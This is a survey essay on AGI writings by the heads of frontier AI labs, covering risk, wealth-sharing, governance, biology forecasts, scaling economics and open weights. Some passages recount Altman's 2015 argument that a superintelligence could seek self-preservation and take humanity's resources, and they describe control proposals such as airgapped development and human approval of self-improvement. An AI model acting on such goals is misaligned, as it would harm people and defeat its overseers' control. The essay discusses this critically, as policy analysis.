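# Essays on AGI by the heads of frontier AI labs, 2015 to 2026

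## The first warnings and proposals, 2015 to 2023

Since 2015 the heads of four leading artificial intelligence companies have published essays, open letters and one book about what advanced AI will do to the world. Sam Altman co-founded and runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei worked there before he co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Some years after Google bought it, he started Inflection AI, and by 2024 he headed Microsoft's AI division. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook and runs its parent company, Meta, was the last of the four to begin publishing such essays, in 2024.

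The essays share some terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though each author sets the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It may be slow or fast, but would probably be fast if AI took over the work of building better AI and so accelerated its own progress, a process called recursive self-improvement. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

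Readers take these essays as forecasts from people who see the newest systems before anyone else, but also as statements of interest, since the same people sell those systems. The news agency AFP observed in Fortune (2025) that Altman's and Amodei's predictions of imminent AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power supply. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, treated the promise of AGI as part of OpenAI's business model. The sums at stake have grown since. According to the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced trillion-dollar stock market listings in 2026. These interests don't make a forecast false, but they make it useful to know what an author thought before he had a company to finance, and in Altman's case there is a record.

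### Extinction without malice

Altman ran Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, when he published a two-part blog post in early 2015. OpenAI did not yet exist. It was announced on 11 December that year, according to his essay *Ten years* (OpenAI, 2025). In the first part of the post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that "superhuman machine intelligence", his term for superintelligence, was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but was unlikely to kill everybody.

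Altman argued that a system indifferent to people could wipe them out while pursuing another goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. Developers give a program a goal to optimise, which he called a fitness function. Most goals, if one thinks about them long enough, could make use of resources that people are using, and some, such as self-preservation, could clearly benefit from there being no people. Altman thought somebody would probably try "survive and reproduce" as a fitness function, and that even if nobody did, survival would be a useful step towards many other goals. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

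Altman relied mostly on the speed of progress to argue that a machine intelligence that had a use for our resources would succeed in taking them. He wrote that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would add further exponential gains, so progress might look slow and then "go vertical". He conceded that it might also be so gradual that people would barely notice. He found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away, though in the second part he guessed at decades. He worried about how many people accepted the danger but dismissed it as remote.

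In the second part, Altman asked the US government, and all others, to regulate the development of superhuman AI. A new agency would look for groups that seemed to be training or using such a system, and companies would periodically show it their current capabilities without disclosing their methods. Past a certain checkpoint, the agency could require developers to work on computers disconnected from all networks, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review. The first superhuman system would have to follow three rules: do no direct or indirect harm to humanity, detect rival systems without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman also wanted public money for groups that complied, especially for safety research, and a longer-term plan for living alongside such systems.

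He wrote that nobody knew how to implement the three rules. He expected the other safeguards to catch accidental errors and little else, since humans would always be the weak link. He also addressed the worry that regulation would give another country the lead, arguing that a little regulation would not overcome the head start of US companies. He singled out Dario Amodei among the people he thanked for reading drafts.

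Two years later, with OpenAI running, Altman was more open to merging people with machines. In *The Merge* (2017), he reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger of humans and machines between 2025 and 2075. He argued that it had already begun, since phones tell people what to do, feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He thought a merger was probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. The alternative was for humanity to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade out. The Nation (2026) contrasted that passage with Altman's assurance in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to augment people, not replace them.

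### An equity fund for every adult

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) turned from human survival to the distribution of wealth. Moore's law is the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman expected AI to make housing, education and food cheaper in a similar way, because labour is the main cost at many stages of producing them and AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. He wrote that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within the following decade, and later do almost everything, including scientific discovery.

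If wages shrink as a share of income, a tax on wages applies to less of that income. Altman proposed taxing companies and land, which he expected to hold most of the wealth. Companies above a certain valuation would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to an American Equity Fund. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value each year, in dollars. The fund would distribute the shares and dollars to every citizen over 18.

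| Step | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Both double in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| The tax itself lowers values by 15% | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax of 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Share of each of 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

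Altman calculated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year. Without the doubling, they would get about half that, $6,800. More than half of the payment would be in shares rather than cash. He also counted all $50 trillion of company value as taxable, although he meant to exempt smaller firms.

The timing is also awkward. To soften the transition, Altman wanted the full 2.5% rate to apply only once the economy had grown by half, and he noted that the last such growth, up to 2019, took 13 years. At that pace, the full rate would begin three years after the payment it was meant to fund. The ten-year figure works only if growth speeds up. Altman expected AI to make that happen, but he also said people would get the $13,500 even if growth did not speed up.

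In GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, raised the standard objection to wealth taxes. If the state taxes only companies and land, people will move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. If it taxes those too, someone has to value things that rarely change hands, every year and for every person. But Gale loved the idea of making everybody an owner. Altman answered that a company, unlike a person's belongings, has a share price, so the state can easily take a portion of it. His answer addresses the valuation problem better than the avoidance problem. Altman also told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously, but said his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

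Altman's 2021 idea was still under discussion in 2026. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, seeded in part by AI companies, that would pay returns to citizens, as Fortune (2026) reported. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public trust. Altman told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not with 50%. Soon afterwards he indicated that the Trump administration was working on a voluntary scheme, whereas his 2021 proposal had been a compulsory tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal Sanders had taken up, objected that a voluntary stake would probably carry no votes and that this administration or the next could unwind it.

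### Gradual deployment and its critics

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, set out the company's strategy. Altman defined AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI would release a series of increasingly powerful systems instead of building AGI in private and unveiling it at the end. People and legislators could then see what was happening and write rules while the stakes were low, and the company would learn from real use, which is often stranger than theory. Altman wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". If releases came to do more harm than good, OpenAI would change course. He also favoured independent audits before new releases, government insight into the largest training runs, and an eventual agreement among the most advanced developers to limit growth in the computing power they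 use for training.

In the most contested passage, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff. They thought an early AGI would be easier to coordinate around and would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning available computing power that a sudden advance could exploit. A reader in the LessWrong forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* explained the reasoning with an example. If all work on AGI stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever then built one could probably run it on a small cluster or even a laptop. An early AGI, by contrast, would need so much hardware that it could grow only as fast as people could build more, and a slow takeoff would leave time to solve safety problems by experiment.

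Others in the thread were unconvinced. One pointed out that developers were still spending far less on computing than they could, so an AGI built very soon would still have plenty of room to expand. Another thought ChatGPT had intensified the race and so made coordination harder. I think the most damaging objection came in a later comment, which noted that Altman had begun raising money to manufacture more AI chips. That is hard to reconcile with fearing a surplus of computing power.

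Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Soares later published his comments, along with blunter versions of them. He applauded Altman for treating the risks as existential and OpenAI for promising to assist a safety-minded rival in the final stretch instead of racing it. But he did not believe that releasing weak systems would smooth out the sharp changes he expected, and he suspected the policy was a rationalisation for doing work that was fun. Altman had written that progress in safety and in capability often go together. Soares agreed that the two are connected but said this missed the point, because capability was so far ahead that alignment researchers would need many years to catch up even if it stopped advancing. He thought OpenAI was on track "to get everyone killed". Soares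 reported that Altman adjusted some wording but did not engage much with the arguments. They disagreed about whether lessons from weak systems carry over to the first system strong enough to do irreversible harm, which experience with weak systems cannot settle in advance.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* by asking readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and pumping oil until then. He argued that even harmless chatbots do damage by shortening the time left for alignment research. The forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which cut that time from twenty years to eight, though Alexander thought the shift was overdone. He also pointed out that Altman's case for gradual release does not support the pace of OpenAI's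 releases. A gradualist would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4.

Alexander then gave the three best arguments he could for moving fast, though he doubted all of them. Responsible developers might do better to keep their lead now and use it to slow down later, when there are dangerous systems to study. Fast progress today might use up the easy improvements, so that a later AI could not find them all at once. An early scare might bring governments together while there was still time. As evidence against the first argument, he noted that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. He still welcomed the commitments in the post and wanted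 them made precise, starting with who decides when the promise to stop competing takes effect.

Some critics considered the whole discussion hype. Futurism's *Experts slam OpenAI's meaningless new promises about AGI* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who wrote that AGI is "not a scientific concept, it's a sci-fi marketing ploy". He expected AI to improve steadily, with no moment at which it turns into AGI. Altman's view on that last point was similar, since he described the first AGI as just one point on a continuum. The charge of marketing is harder to test. It is consistent with OpenAI's position in 2023, but it doesn't fit Altman's warnings of 2015.

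### An inspectorate for superintelligence

In May 2023 Altman wrote about governance again, with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) makes three proposals in case that happens.

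The first was coordination among the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain annual rate, an idea Altman and Brockman returned to in 2026. In February Altman had discussed limiting growth in computing power, which can be counted. Capability is what people fear, but it is much harder to measure, and the three authors didn't specify a unit or a rate.

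The second proposal was an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit deployment and set security requirements. Companies could adopt parts of the regime voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. The agency would deal only with existential risk, and each country would decide other questions, such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The third proposal was technical research on making a superintelligence safe, which the essay called an open question.

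The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out that OpenAI's leaders never specified what superintelligence is. The omission matters because their proposals depend on where the threshold for superintelligence lies. They placed OpenAI's products at the time below it, judging the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies.

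"Governance of superintelligence" defends building superintelligence on the grounds that it should lead to a much better world and that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". The essay argues that because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building falls each year, and the number of builders is rising, a ban would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail. This argument is in tension with the essay's proposal for an inspectorate. Nuclear inspections work, as far as they do, because weapons need scarce material that inspectors can track, and the essay suggests that chips and electricity could play the same part. If costs keep falling, projects will need less of both and become harder to detect. One possible answer is that an inspectorate has to watch only a few very large projects at any one time, while a ban must hold everywhere and permanently.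 That is a fair answer as long as the dangerous systems are also the expensive ones.

### Suleyman's containment problem

Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, in September 2023. He gives synthetic biology nearly as much weight as AI, and superintelligence is not his main concern. He starts by observing that inventors lose control of what they invent. In an excerpt introduced by Rowe (2025) in *FROM THE PAGE*, he remarks that Henry Ford could not stop a car accident. He uses "containment" to mean keeping control of a technology despite this tendency, and he names four features of the new technologies that make containment hard.

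- Asymmetry: cheap tools give a few people the power to do enormous harm, and defence costs far more than attack. One engineered pathogen could start a pandemic.
- Hyper-evolution: the technologies improve very quickly, through fast cycles of trial and revision, and rules lag behind.
- Omni-use: they are as general as electricity, so a state cannot restrict the dangerous uses without touching the useful ones.
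- Autonomy: the systems act more and more without human direction, and AI begins to carry out its own research and development.

Suleyman doubts that states will hold back, because they depend too heavily on the economic benefits. If they do nothing, cheap and powerful tools reach everyone, including those who want to use them for mass murder. If they try to prevent every misuse, they have to watch everyone. His publisher, Penguin, described the book as a search for a narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024), reviewing it in *AI's Wave* for Issues in Science and Technology, went through his ten steps:

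1. Fund safety engineering on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audit safety measures to verify that they work.
3. Buy time by slowing development, perhaps through export controls.
4. Get critics to build technology themselves.
5. Tie corporate profit to a wider purpose.
6. Have governments build technology, set standards and keep expertise in-house.
7. Negotiate international agreements comparable to the nuclear treaties.
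8. Win real commitment to containment from the people who develop the technology.
9. Build popular movements behind it.
10. Make all of these work together.

Reviewers repeatedly pointed to a contradiction. Suleyman called one chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible", and Kirkus Reviews quoted his conclusion: "And yet for all our sakes, containment must be possible." The two titles can be reconciled if "must" expresses a need. Containment looks impossible on present trends, but the stakes are too high to accept that, so the trends have to change. The ten steps then have to show how to change them, but Mitcham and Fuchs found that he had spent three quarters of the book arguing persuasively that containment was impossible. They thought the Apollo comparison naive, because landing on the moon was a well-defined engineering task and making AI safe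 across rival countries is not. They also could not see who would carry out a global programme. Suleyman acknowledges this problem, writing that there is no functional "we" to fix the problems of technology, and proposes to build one.

The Yale law professor Scott Shapiro pressed the same point in a Guardian review that Picciano reprinted. Suleyman wants companies to spend 20% of their research budgets on safety, but gives them no reason to divert the money from new products. He also wants a treaty against proliferation, but doesn't explain how to enforce it beyond saying that it "means real censorship, possibly beyond national borders". Shapiro disliked that idea, and it does lead back towards the surveillance Suleyman set out to avoid. Shapiro was also less worried than Suleyman. He wrote that AI research has stalled before and that societies do punish abuses, as China did when it imprisoned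 the scientist who edited the genes of twin girls. He also noted that Suleyman does not support a moratorium on the technology and had just started a new AI company.

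## The promise of abundance, 2024 to 2025

In the autumn of 2024 Altman and Amodei each published an essay on the good that advanced AI might do. Altman posted his, *The Intelligence Age*, on 23 September. Most commentators focused on one sentence. In it, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Counting from that date, 1,000 days end in June 2027, 2,000 in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 4,000 in September 2035. VentureBeat converted only 1,000 days, or 2.7 years, which made the forecast look bolder than it was. On a natural reading, the forecast was for the first half of the 2030s.

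Altman argued for it only briefly. In a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, he explained that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had worked, had improved predictably with scale, and had attracted increasing resources. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) called the essay enthusiastic but short on specifics. Altman left out the fear that a superintelligence might turn against its makers, which he had written about in 2015. He warned instead that without enough chips and energy, countries would fight wars over AI and mostly rich people would use it.

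### Powerful AI and what limits it

Amodei supplied far more detail in October. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, avoided the term AGI, which he found imprecise and burdened with hype, and wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels.
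- It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including giving instructions to people and ordering materials.
- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together.

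Dario Amodei summed up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. His forecasts covered the five to ten years after its arrival, so nobody can call them late until people agree that powerful AI exists. He repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's risks.

To predict what such a system would do, Amodei proposed asking how much greater intelligence helps with a given task, and what limits the task once intelligence is plentiful. He adapted the economic idea of marginal returns, in which adding more of one input helps less when another is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. This reasoning led him to a position between two views he rejected. One was that the system would transform the world within days, which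 he thought was wrong because building hardware and running experiments take time. The other was that extra intelligence would add little because data and social habits already limit progress. He named five limits on what intelligence can achieve and thought AI could loosen some of them over time.

| Limit | Amodei's example | How AI might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
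| Need for data | Physicists lack the results to choose between theories | Faster construction of a larger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | In biology, tools that intervene precisely |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials | Better trial systems, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

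### A century of biology in a decade

His best-known forecast is that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, a "compressed 21st century". He reached it as follows:

1. Powerful AI would act as a biologist, designing and directing experiments, and would do much more than analyse data that people had collected.
2. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.
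3. Talent limits the rate of these discoveries. The same few people make them repeatedly, often on small budgets, and often years late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
4. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel.
5. The rate could therefore rise at least tenfold, and ten times 5 to 10 years is 50 to 100 years.

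Amodei did not predict a hundredfold speedup in progress because some experiments must follow others and each takes time. He could imagine 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but found it hard to imagine 100 years of progress in a single year.

The calculation depends on an assumption he mentions in passing, that everything else in biology mostly follows from the major discoveries. Those discoveries might instead account for half of progress, with the other half continuing at its old pace. If the two halves add up, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress. If each advance needs both kinds of work in sequence, overall progress would be less than twice as fast. Economists call the slow part a weak link. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Jones and Tonetti showed that automation causes explosive growth only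 if it removes every weak link in production.

Amodei expected the compressed century to make nearly all infectious diseases preventable or treatable, prevent Alzheimer's, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He thought cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more, and noted that cancer death rates already fall by about 2% a year. At that rate, deaths would fall by 87% in a century and by 95% in almost 150 years, so his estimate requires somewhat more than a century of ordinary progress.

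Critics from biology focused on experiments. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replied in November 2024 that cloning a piece of DNA takes up to a week, that human cells divide about once a day, and that nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. One London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. McCarty acknowledged that Amodei had listed the same obstacles. But McCarty wanted faster experiments and better measurements first, because AI models need the data, while Amodei expected AI to invent the faster methods. McCarty also thought AI would probably help remove the obstacles sooner, so their views were fairly close.

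Clinical trials are a more serious difficulty. In *Evolving Drug Discovery*, Kazimi (2026), who runs the drug company Nimbus Therapeutics, wrote that discovery takes the first four years of a decade or more of work. Even instant discovery would leave at least six years. Amodei had already argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months because they worked very well. He thought a good drug could get through trials in about a year.

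Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics, objected in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that a trial's chance of success is separate from how long it takes. Teslo used osteoporosis as a test case because researchers can already pick good drugs for it by testing them on rats. Final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet they need 10,000 to 16,000 patients, three to five years and $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers must wait for them to occur. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late development.

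Her example does not fully answer Amodei, who was writing about drugs with large effects, because a drug can be likely to pass its trial and still have a modest effect. But even a drug that prevented every fracture would need a trial long enough for fractures to occur among the patients who did not take it. The wait would be longest for treatments that slow ageing. Amodei conceded in a footnote that humanity might double its lifespan within the decade without knowing it yet, and he hoped for biological markers that would show results early. Teslo reported that it took 12 years to qualify bone density as such a marker for osteoporosis, mainly because companies held the data separately, funding was weak and the regulatory process was slow. By Amodei's own list, the forecast is strongest for laboratory discoveries and weakest for proven treatments that reach patients, especially treatments that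 extend lifespan.

### Minds, poor countries, democracy and work

Amodei assumed the same tenfold acceleration in neuroscience. He expected progress from new drugs and genetics, tools that measure and control individual neurons, ideas about learning gained from building AI, and behavioural help such as an AI coach. Together these might cure most depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress. He was less sure about conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, and he expected uploading minds to computers to take longer than ten years.

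He was more cautious about poverty, because economies involve corruption and many human constraints. Income per person was about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from economic policy made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He wrote that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. If the population didn't grow, which would lower income per person, 20% growth would turn $2,000 into about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so the region would need the full decade. He was more hopeful about health, and guessed that perhaps half the medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

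Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace, because propagandists and secret police can use it as readily as their opponents can. He therefore proposed that democracies form a coalition, secure the supply of chips, and delay their adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined. He developed the argument about chips in later essays on China. Within countries, he hoped AI would help dissidents evade censorship, make courts more consistent and help people get the public services they are entitled to.

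Amodei expected people to stay useful at work for a while. If AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and can occupy the whole workforce. In the long run, he thought AI would become so cheap and capable that this would stop being true, and the present economic system would no longer make sense. He thought a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer. Altman had put a figure on the payment from his proposed fund in 2021, but Amodei said he had no clear answers. He worried less about meaning, which he thought people find mostly in relationships, and he noted that he enjoys video games even though others play them better.

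### Altman's three observations

In *Reflections*, from January 2025, Altman (2025) looked back on November 2023, when the board fired him on a video call while he was in a Las Vegas hotel room, then announced it in a blog post. He called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and said that nobody could get satisfactory answers at the time about what had happened or why, but he did not give the reasons himself. Later he said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and that it was beginning to aim at superintelligence.

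The strength of that claim depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Three Observations*, published a month after *Reflections*, Altman called AGI a weakly defined term and used it to mean a system that handles increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Altman's standard is easier to meet, since a system can reach human level in many fields and still fail at most paid work.

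*Three Observations* is Altman's most compact statement of the economics behind the forecasts:

1. A model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.
3. The social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence grows super-exponentially.

The first observation rests on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve as their size, data and computing power grow. Researchers usually measure how badly a model predicts text, and find that each tenfold increase in resources cuts the error by a similar proportion. A logarithm works the same way, since multiplying the resources by ten always adds the same amount. Improvement is therefore predictable but increasingly expensive, because going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds only as much as going from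 $1 million to $10 million.

The tenfold fall in cost described in the second observation offsets the expense. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year and the fall applies to training as well as use.

| Year | AI of the 2025 level that $1 million buys | Or the best level it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 unit | The 2025 level |
| 2026 | 10 units | One step higher |
| 2027 | 100 units | Two steps higher |
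| 2028 | 1,000 units | Three steps higher |

A constant budget thus buys one more step each year. A developer who wants two steps a year must multiply its spending by ten every year, and Altman offered the third observation to justify that spending. Super-exponential growth means that each step multiplies the value by a larger factor than the step before. Since each step multiplies the cost only by ten, value must eventually exceed cost. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gave no data for the third observation, although his conclusion depends on it more than on the other two.

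Altman wrote that the price per token, the fragment of a word that a model processes, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At his rule of tenfold a year, it would have fallen only about 15-fold in the 14 months between the two launches. OpenAI's list prices fell by less than either figure. GPT-4 started at $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output, and GPT-4o at $5 and $15, a sixfold fall for input and a fourfold fall for output. Altman may have had the smaller GPT-4o mini in mind, which was priced at 15 cents for input and 60 cents for output, 200 and 100 times cheaper than GPT-4.

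Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, criticized the wording that the first and third observations share. "Linearly increasing intelligence" makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of something, and Brock argued that nobody has established this. He compared intelligence scores to the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, a ranking that people misread as an amount. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

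The objection is sound, and it damages the third observation most, because whether the curve is super-exponential depends on how the steps in intelligence are spaced. But Altman could drop the word "intelligence" and define one step as ten times the resources. He would then be claiming that the value of AI grows faster than any fixed power of the resources spent on it. That is an extraordinarily strong claim, though the original wording makes this hard to see, and investors could test it against revenue.

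### A smooth takeoff and a gigawatt a week

By June 2025 Altman thought the takeoff had begun. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) describes several self-reinforcing processes. AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". AI's economic value was funding more data centres, and robots might one day build other robots. He still expected the change to feel manageable, because people quickly get used to marvels and because exponential growth is a smooth curve, even though it looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back.

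This explains why a takeoff might feel gentle to people living through it, but it doesn't show that the takeoff would be slow. Altman wrote that progress would be quite different if AI did a decade's research in a month. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a better reason to expect a slow takeoff. In its economic model of AI that does AI research, any research tasks that still need people take up a growing share of the cost and eventually determine how fast the research goes. This reason no longer applies once AI can do all the tasks.

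Altman said that 2025 had already brought agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 would likely bring systems that find novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the physical world. The forecast for 2026 came true most clearly in mathematics. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model the same month to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that on 4 December OpenAI published a model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. These results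 also meet one part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, that it can prove unsolved theorems, in the earliest year he had named. They don't test his hopes for biology, because proofs don't require work with cell cultures or patients.

In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), Altman treated computing power as the main limit on what AI could do. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts, AI might find a cure for cancer or might tutor every student on earth, but that a shortage would force people to choose between them. He wanted a "factory" that could add a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and said building it would take years. Amodei thought a cancer cure would also have to wait for experiments and trials, however much computing power was available.

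Altman's target of a gigawatt a week amounts to 52 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's Stargate project planned 10 gigawatts for $500 billion, and at that price 52 would cost $2.6 trillion. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year, which would pay for about 15 gigawatts if all of it went to such data centres. OpenAI had committed roughly $600 billion to computing through 2030, according to Moneywise, enough for 12 weeks at Altman's pace. Equipment supply is another obstacle, since buyers now wait up to four years for large transformers that used to arrive in 7 to 14 months. Altman set no deadline, but the industry remains far below his target.

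### The charge of self-interest

Altman ends *Abundant Intelligence* by promising news about financing and calling more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue". Critics had already suspected a sales pitch when *The Intelligence Age* appeared. OpenAI was then reportedly about to raise some $6 billion at a $150 billion valuation, and Axios observed that this gave Altman plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could become.

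O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, called the forecasts of AI leaders "politics masked as predictions" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema. In his view, they present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect present harms, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers. He mainly criticized warnings of catastrophe, but promises of abundance can also make the technology seem worth almost any sacrifice.

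Self-interest explains the timing of some essays, and what Altman left out of them, better than it explains *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei listed the obstacles to his own forecasts and admitted that AI might strengthen dictators. He also anticipated the charge, and gave four reasons for usually writing about risks instead of benefits. He wrote that companies that praise their own technology can sound like propagandists, that he disliked AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and that talk of radical futures tends to pick up the tone of science fiction, which makes people take it less seriously. He also thought his efforts could do more about the risks, because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway. This last reason depends on his view that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything, which O'Sullivan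 disputes.

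## Open models, export controls, interpretability and machine consciousness, 2024 to 2025

### Giving the weights away

In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model at the time. Zuckerberg defended this business decision the same day in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, his first essay on AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it. Specialists would call the release open weights, because open source also includes the training data and code, as Lambert (2026) explained in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that disclosed its training data fully enough to count as open source.

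Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced the closed versions of Unix sold by large companies. He thought developers would want a model they could adapt with their own data, without sending that data to a supplier who might later change the product or the price. They could also run it for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Because Apple's rules limit what Meta can offer on the iPhone, he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He added that giving Llama away cost Meta little because the company did not sell access to its models.

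He argued that open models should cause fewer accidents because more people can examine them. Governments and large institutions have far more computing power than criminals, so he thought they should be able to keep deliberate misuse in check as long as everyone has similar models. He expected China to steal closed models anyway, since a model fits on a thumb drive.

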